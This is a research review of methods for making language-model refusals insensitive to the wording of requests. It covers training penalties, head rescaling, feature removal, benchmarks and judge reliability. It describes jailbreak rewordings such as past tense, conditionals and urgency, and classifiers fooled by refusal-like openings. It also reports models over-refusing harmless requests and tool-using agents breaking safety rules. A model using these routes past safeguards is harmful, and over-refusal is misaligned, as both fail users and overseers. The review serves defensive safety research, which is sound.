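A cue that carries some meaning of its own was harder to remove. The researchers inserted actors' names that usually matched a film review's sentiment. A misleading name cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 76% on unaltered reviews to 57%. With a strong IRM penalty, accuracy fell less, from 72% to 67%, but it started 4 points lower. Grammar could pose the same problem, because it sometimes carries meaning too.

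Environments must also contain the same share of harmful requests. Suppose the model flags 75% of harmful requests and 25% of harmless ones. A flagged request is then harmful 75% of the time in an environment where half the requests are harmful, but only 25% of the time in one where a tenth are. IRM would penalize even a good signal of harm because it would look unstable across the two environments.

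Earlier results on text were mixed. Grunenwald and colleagues review work on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that work, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of writing, and more when researchers built them to differ in a known bias. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, conceded in December 2026 that there was limited evidence that it outperformed ordinary training, and that there is no recipe for choosing environments. This weakens the case for using IRM on grammar. Trainers who know that commands are the problem can balance the forms directly, so IRM would be most useful for cues that nobody has identified, if existing datasets happen to differ in them.

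### The nearest test on refusals

No published study appears to have trained refusals with IRM itself, so the evidence for it comes from other tasks. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) adapts the IRMv1 penalty to unlearning, which means training a model to forget something. The paper uses fine-tuning datasets as the environments, so the penalty protects against later fine-tuning rather than rewording.

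The closest experiment on refusals uses a relative of IRM called V-REx, which penalizes differences in performance between environments:

L = average of R_c + λ · variance of R_c,

where R_c is the expected loss, or negative reward, on version c of the requests. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, applied it while training Qwen 2.5 14B by reinforcement learning. Some versions of each request had checkable answers, such as multiple choice, and others were open-ended requests in misleading framings. The table gives the share of requests that the model handled correctly in every version:

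| Training | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning alone** | 71% | 14% |
| **With V-REx** | 35% | 9% |
| **With a one-sided penalty** | 85% | 61% |

V-REx made the model less consistent, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its symmetric variance penalty. If the loss is 0.1 on multiple-choice versions and 0.5 on open ones, training can remove the variance by lowering the open loss or by raising the multiple-choice loss to 0.5. Their method fixes the multiple-choice loss as a target, so the penalty can only move the open loss towards it. Consistency training uses a frozen copy of the model for the same purpose.

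The safety prompts came from AdvBench, which contains only harmful requests, so the gain could partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse all requests. The versions also differed in format and framing, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of grammar.

### The right penalty depends on the cause

Another kind of penalty compares a model's scores across forms without needing two versions of any request. Veitch and colleagues show that the right comparison depends on how the data arose. Write f(X) for the model's score, Z for the form and Y for the label. If the label shapes the text, a counterfactually invariant model must satisfy

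f(X) independent of Z, given Y.

If the text determines the label and a common cause links label and form, it must instead satisfy

f(X) independent of Z.

If the text determines the label but the link comes from selection, the first condition applies again, under an extra assumption.

The two conditions can give opposite results for the same model. In set A of the thought experiment, a perfect model refuses 90% of the commands and 10% of the questions, because those are the shares that are harmful. The second condition would penalize it for that difference. The first compares harmful commands with harmful questions, and harmless commands with harmless questions, so the perfect model passes. The first condition probably suits refusal data. Some people set out to write harmful requests, so the label comes before the text, and others select and label existing requests.

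A model can meet the right condition and still change its decisions when requests are reworded. For example, it might refuse half of the harmful requests only when they are phrased as commands and the other half only when they are phrased as questions. Its refusal rate would be the same for both forms, but switching the form of any harmful request would change the decision. These penalties are most useful when nobody can produce reworded versions of the requests. Software can change a request's grammar, so consistency training is the more direct choice there.

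### Taking the cue out of the text

Causality-aware post-training removes the misleading cue before the model sees it. Gui and Ji (2025) used it in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* on reasoning problems, where a model may rely on familiar associations between events instead of the stated rules. They used GPT-4o mini to replace each event with a placeholder, then replaced each placeholder with a random capital letter. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on the altered problems and altered the test problems in the same way.

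PrOntoQA is a set of logic problems. In one test version, the researchers swapped events to contradict common sense, and in another they replaced them with nonsense words. These are the accuracies when the model wrote out its reasoning:

| Training | Ordinary problems | Against common sense | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 examples, original text** | 99.5% | 70.8% | 79.0% |
| **100 examples, letters** | 87.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
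| **90% of the data, original text** | 100% | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| **90% of the data, letters** | 99.5% | 93.0% | 96.8% |

With little data, the method gained 12 points on problems that defied common sense and lost 12 on ordinary ones. The paper reports a loss within 3% on ordinary problems, but this is true only of the runs with more data. On CLadder, a set of problems about cause and effect, the letters added 7 to 9 points with 100 examples but made almost no difference with the larger set of examples.

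The method can't be applied to refusals without changes. The answer to a logic problem depends on its structure and not on the names it uses, but the harm in a request depends on the actions and objects it names. A version for refusals would keep those words and rewrite every request in one standard grammatical form. The rewriting model would have to preserve the intent, and any mistake it made would affect the refusal decision.

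### Removing features inside the model

Trainers can also remove the cue from the model's internal values without changing the text. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, which does this using features found by sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which gender alone revealed the profession. They identified the features that affected its predictions, looked at the texts that activated each one, and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to the task, such as features that promote female-associated words.

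The edited classifier did as well on balanced data as one from which the researchers had removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Choosing those features requires balanced data with gender labels, and SHIFT needs neither. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) tested the same idea on Gemma 2 2B, with a language model judging the features, and also improved a biased classifier. Scores with and without the judge were closely correlated (r = 0.81), so inspecting features carefully may add less than it seems to.

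The imperative feature in Gemma 2 2B promotes refusal, so deleting it without retraining the model could lead the model to answer more harmful commands and would not make it refuse harmful questions. The model would have to relearn refusal while the feature was absent. Someone would also have to decide which features are irrelevant, which is hard when a feature reflects both meaning and form.

### Rescaling the heads that respond to tense

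In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) combined an internal edit with retraining to repair the past-tense weakness. They compared harmful requests that a model refused only in the present tense with ones it refused in both tenses, and looked for attention heads that mattered only in the first group. Switching these heads off cut harmful answers to past-tense requests by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for random heads.

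The next step adjusts the heads instead of silencing them. Each head's output H becomes

H′ = H ⊙ s,

which multiplies every number in H by its own factor in s. Training changes only these factors, so that harmful past-tense requests lead to refusals. The factors then stay fixed while ordinary fine-tuning on refusals changes the rest of the model. Finally, the researchers remove the factors. The aim is for the model to learn a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the faulty heads.

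| Model | Harmful past-tense requests answered | Harmless requests refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 42% → 8% | 29% → 67% | 68.2% → 68.2% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 51% → 8% | 13% → 71% | 74.2% → 74.0% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 38% → 19% | 71% → 88% | 72.2% → 72.2% |
| **OLMo 2 7B** | 28% → 9% | 44% → 69% | 60.5% → 60.6% |

The method preserved general knowledge but increased refusals of harmless requests by 17.5 to 57.6 points. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which says the method minimizes over-refusal. The harmless requests came from OR-Bench-Hard, a deliberately difficult set, so over-refusal of everyday requests would be lower.

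ASGuard's advantage over plain fine-tuning is not large either. Llama fine-tuned on a mixture with 5% past-tense refusals answered 21% of harmful requests and refused 51% of harmless ones. With 30% refusals, it answered 3% and refused 80%. With ASGuard, the figures were 8% and 67%, slightly better than linear interpolation between the two fine-tuning results. ASGuard's clearest benefit was on Gemma, where both fine-tuning mixtures stopped every past-tense attack but lowered the MMLU score, in one case to 43.1%.

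After retraining, most of the original heads in Llama were no longer among those behind the remaining failures. Yet a probe could still read the tense of a request from several of them, in some cases slightly more accurately than before. Retraining seems to have changed how the model uses information about tense without erasing it, which is what a model needs to refuse harmful past-tense requests and still answer questions about history. Park and colleagues did not test whether the retrained model still answers such questions.

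## When should wording matter, and how can invariance be tested?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in the past tense can make it refuse too often, because some past-tense questions really are about the past. "How did the Romans bake bread?" is a question about history, while "How do I bake bread?" is a request for a recipe. Other features of form can also change the meaning. A user who asks "What would happen if I left out the yeast?" wants to know the result and may have no plan to try it. Moving the comma in "No nuts, please" to make "No, nuts please" reverses the request, which could be dangerous for someone with an allergy.

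This is the main objection to making refusals invariant to form, but it applies to some changes much more than to others:

| Change | Harmless example | Can it alter the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| **Token split** | "bread" as one token, or as "br" and "ead" | No, because the text is identical |
| **Spelling error** | "Tell me how to bake braed" | Rarely |
| **Command to question** | "How do I bake bread?" | Rarely |
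| **Passive voice** | "How is bread baked?" | Sometimes, since it may ask how bakeries do it |
| **Conditional** | "If someone wanted to bake bread, how would they do it?" | Sometimes, since it may be purely hypothetical |
| **Past tense** | "How did people bake bread?" | Often, since it may ask for history |
| **Framing or stated purpose** | "My novel is about a baker. How does she bake bread?" | Often, since a scene needs less detail than a recipe |

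### Choosing what to ignore

A model can only be invariant relative to a set of changes that should not affect its response. Changes in how text is split into tokens clearly belong in that set, but whether other changes do is a policy choice. Röttger and colleagues count a question about stealing a car in a video game as safe, so in their test the fictional setting matters. But they accept that a developer might reasonably refuse unsafe requests in fictional settings, because people use fiction to get round refusals. Two developers could disagree about fiction and both have models that are invariant by their own standards.

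For a stated purpose, a one-sided rule may work better. A model can't check whether a user is really a nurse, so a developer might decide that a claim like this should never make the refusal of a harmful request less likely:

P(refuse | t(x)) ≥ P(refuse | x) for harmful x, where t(x) is the request with the claim added.

The rule still lets a stated intention to hurt someone make a refusal more likely.

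A request phrased in the past tense may call for a different answer rather than a refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion read summaries of the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024. The summaries described past-tense requests as potentially harmful, but the models often answered anyway because the requests referred to history. Treating them as historical questions was defensible, but the models sometimes gave more detail than they should have. A test should therefore judge the content of a reply as well as whether the model refused.

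### Harmful and harmless requests in every form

*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) describes a test that has most of the necessary parts. It contains 52 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on related topics. Each request is written in six Korean forms, for a total of 624 prompts: neutral, polite, indirect, urgent, backed by a claim of authority, and with an offer to take responsibility. Three Qwen3 models received each prompt three times without tools and three times with simulated tools, such as file access.

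Without tools, the scorer found no unsafe replies at all. With tools, the models sometimes broke safety rules, most often when the request was urgent:

| Model | Harmful: rules broken, neutral | Harmful: rules broken, urgent | Harmless: task completed, neutral | Harmless: task completed, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 0% | 5.8% | 11.5% | 64.1% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 1.9% | 10.3% | 10.9% | 32.7% |
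| **Qwen3-32B** | 5.1% | 15.4% | 55.1% | 29.5% |

Urgency made the two smaller models more likely to act on any request, harmful or not. It made the largest model more likely to act on harmful requests but less likely to complete harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have missed this difference. Completing a task also takes skill, though, so not every failure on a harmless request was a refusal.

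For harmful requests, the test gave the model a label naming the form, which may have caused part of the effect. Other tests can omit such labels. The wording also added content. Native speakers agreed that the forms kept the intent, but rated the urgent and authority forms high on cues to skip procedural checks. When Kim removed the instructions to skip checks and compared the urgent form with neutral prompts of similar length, urgency still led to more violations in all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

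People therefore need to check what a rewording adds as well as whether it keeps the intent. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), two annotators judged 100 sets, each with three versions of a request. They found that 97% and 100% of the sets kept the intent. The versions were meant to become steadily more explicit, but the annotators reproduced the full intended order for only 38% and 33% of the sets. Versions that keep the intent may therefore still differ in ways the researchers didn't plan. A stricter version of the grammar experiment would have people compare the meanings of its rewordings as well as check their grammar.

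If a model has been trained to handle changes of form, the test needs new requests in new forms. Otherwise the model can pass by having learned the forms or memorized the requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, removed a test prompt if more than half of it consisted of eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt. Changing the grammar breaks up such sequences, so this check could miss a reworded training request. It is safer to put all versions of a request in the training data or all of them in the test.

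### How many replies to take

A perfectly invariant model can still refuse one form of a request and comply with the other, because it samples its replies at random. If it refuses each form 90% of the time, a single reply to each will give different decisions in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases.

Repeated replies reduce this noise. Let p_a and p_b be the true refusal probabilities in two forms, and let p̂_a and p̂_b be the shares of refusals in n independent replies to each. Then

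E[(p̂_a − p̂_b)²] = (p_a − p_b)² + [p_a(1 − p_a) + p_b(1 − p_b)] / n.

Only the first term on the right measures sensitivity to form. For the invariant model above, the noise term is 0.18 with one reply and 0.009 with 20. Researchers can estimate the noise term by sampling the same form twice, then subtract it. Chang and colleagues took 20 replies per prompt and corrected for noise in a similar way, using the agreement between odd- and even-numbered replies.

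A fair test of a remedy should cover several pretrained models, because collecting more replies from one model can't show whether a training method would work again on another. Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to two copies of each of 75 small models, which came from separate pretraining runs. How often each prompt got past refusals correlated at 0.984 between two copies of the same pretrained model, but at only 0.811 between models pretrained separately on the same data. A weakness to one form of request could vary in the same way.

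### A model that looks invariant because it refuses more

Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. Scores are normally distributed with a mean of 2 for harmful commands and 0 for harmless ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Phrasing a request as a conditional lowers its score by 1.

| Model | Harmful commands answered | Harmful conditionals answered | Harmless commands refused | Harmless conditionals refused |
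|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold 1** | 16% | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| **Threshold −1** | 0.1% | 2% | 84% | 50% |
| **Threshold 1, form ignored** | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to −1 cuts the gap in refusal rates between harmful commands and harmful conditionals from 34 points to 2. A test with only harmful requests would rank the second model as the safest of the three and as almost invariant. But phrasing a request as a conditional still lowers its score by 1. The 34-point gap now appears among the harmless requests, most of which the model refuses. The third model is the only one whose refusals don't depend on form.

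XSTest's look-alike safe prompts expose this kind of false improvement. They come in ten types of 25, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, harmless targets, definitions and historical events. Röttger and colleagues labelled every reply by hand for several models from 2023:

| Model | Unsafe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
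| **Llama 2, original instructions** | 99.5% | 38% | 21.6% |
| **Llama 2, no instructions** | 97.5% | 14% | 15.6% |
| **GPT-4** | 97.5% | 6.4% | 2% |
| **Mistral 7B, no instructions** | 23.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 without instructions have the same score on the unsafe prompts, but Llama 2 fully refused more than twice as many of the safe prompts. With its original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 8 of the 25 questions about historical events, so this type of question could reveal a model that has learned to refuse questions about the past.

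XSTest can't currently measure sensitivity to grammar because all its prompts are questions. Rewriting its 450 prompts in all eight grammatical forms would give 3,600 prompts and test both properties at once. Röttger and colleagues also warn that XSTest can reveal specific weaknesses but can't prove that a model is well calibrated in general.

### Judges that look for stock phrases

Every rate in such a test depends on the judge that labels the replies. The simplest judges search for stock phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a successful attack if it has at least ten characters, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and isn't an error or block from the provider. This rule counts a confused reply as a success and a full answer that includes one of the phrases as a refusal.

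Both errors occur in practice. A phrase-matching judge counted GPT-4's advice about a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply opened with condolences. It also labeled only 7.5% of Mistral 7B's replies to unsafe XSTest prompts as refusals, while people labeled 23.5% as full refusals and another 12.5% as partial ones. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested GPT-4o mini on direct harmful requests, the success rate was 34% according to their rule-based judge and 1% according to their GPT-4 judge.

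Phrase matching is especially risky in a test of invariance because it can show a difference between forms where none exists. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful commands and 90% of harmful conditionals. If all its refusals of commands contain a stock phrase but only half its refusals of conditionals do, phrase matching will give refusal rates of 90% and 45%.

Language models make better judges, though their accuracy depends on their design. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 replies, but it may have had an advantage because those replies come from the work that introduced it. On a harder set without outright refusals, a judge that gives a single overall verdict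 was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the attacks it labeled successful had failed.

Agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge uses the right evidence. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 language models pairs of replies that were identical except that one included an apology. The right verdict was a tie, but nine of the 11 favoured the reply with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. Judges that agreed more closely with people were not consistently more resistant to features such as apologies. If most safe replies in a human-labelled set contain an apology, a judge can agree with the labels just by detecting apologies.

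### Safety classifiers that mistake refusal wording for safety

*When Refusal Looks Safe* found a similar weakness in classifiers built specifically to judge safety. The researchers took 282 replies that people had labelled harmful and added a refusal-like sentence at the start, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They tried three such sentences, along with three control sentences that express no refusal. The table gives the share of harmful replies for which at least one sentence changed the verdict from harmful to harmless:

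| Classifier | Refusal-like sentence | Control sentence | Refusal-like sentence, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WildGuard 7B** | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| **GuardReasoner 1B** | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| **Llama Guard 3 1B** | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| **GuardReasoner 8B** | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| **Qwen3Guard 0.6B** | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| **Llama Guard 3 8B** | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| **Qwen3Guard 8B** | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
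| **Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B** | 5.6% | 5.3% | – |
| **Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B** | 4.9% | 3.6% | – |

WildGuard recognised only 67% of these replies as harmful before the sentences were added, so the additions hid more than half of what it would have caught. Its training set, mentioned earlier, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts but no refusals labelled harmful. The two Nemotron models learned from more varied safe replies, such as explanations and offers of other help, and refusal-like sentences affected them little more than the controls did. This fits the idea that the training data causes the shortcut, but the classifiers also differ in other ways.

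The remedy switches off parts of the classifier without retraining it. Each attention head and each MLP neuron gets a gate that is either 1 (keep) or 0 (remove). With M for the full set of gates, the researchers minimized

L = 10 · L_normal(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 · L_sparse.

L_normal is low if the kept parts reproduce the classifier's normal verdicts. L_shortcut is low if the removed parts, used in place of the kept ones, reproduce the classifier's mistaken verdicts. L_sparse limits how much the method removes. The average failure rate of the seven treated classifiers fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while their overall accuracy at detecting harm (measured by the F1 score) hardly changed. The two GuardReasoner models improved least.

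### What this means for the grammar experiment

In the experiment on grammatical forms, a reply counted as a success only if WildGuard labeled it both compliant and harmful, so a mistake on either label would leave a harmful answer uncounted. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, the added sentences also changed WildGuard's compliance label to refusal for 51.5% of the harmful replies. But the researchers inserted those sentences deliberately, and nobody has reported how often the models in the grammar experiment opened with a refusal and then gave a harmful answer. WildGuard does much better on ordinary replies. Joad and colleagues found that it matched the majority of three annotators on 89.5% of them, and the disputed replies mostly mixed refusal with help.

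The shortcut would make the reported rates of harmful answers too low, but it probably didn't create the differences between forms. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of commands and 50% of conditionals, a gap of 40 points. The measured gap depends on how many of these answers the judge catches:

| Harmful answers caught | Commands, measured | Conditionals, measured | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
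| **60% for commands, 90% for conditionals** | 6% | 45% | 39 points |
| **90% for commands, 60% for conditionals** | 9% | 30% | 21 points |

Models rarely answer harmful commands, so the gap hardly changes if WildGuard misses some of those answers, and it shrinks if WildGuard misses answers to conditionals. For missed answers to account for even the smallest rise in the experiment, 15 points, WildGuard would have had to miss every harmful answer in ten tries for at least 15 of the 100 commands.

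This error is more likely to have affected the retraining result. Safety training changes how replies begin, so the copy trained on varied grammar might have opened more of its harmful answers with refusal wording. If so, the improvement measured with WildGuard is too large. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 85% to 8% on conditionals, but the true final rate could be higher than 8%.

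The direction of a judge's errors also varies between studies. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, seven of the eight disagreements between a pair of judges and a human annotator were answers that the judges had labelled as declined. But in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges wrongly flagged six and seven of 185 replies as unsafe and missed only one unsafe reply each. Researchers therefore have to measure both kinds of error for their own test, and separately for each form. The 120 replies that Klerings and colleagues labelled by hand come to about 15 per form, too few for this. With several hundred labels per form, made by people who can't see which form the request had, they could correct each rate by

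h = (m − f) / (s − f),

where m is the measured rate of harmful answers, s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. If m is 30%, s is 60% and f is 2%, the corrected rate is 48%.
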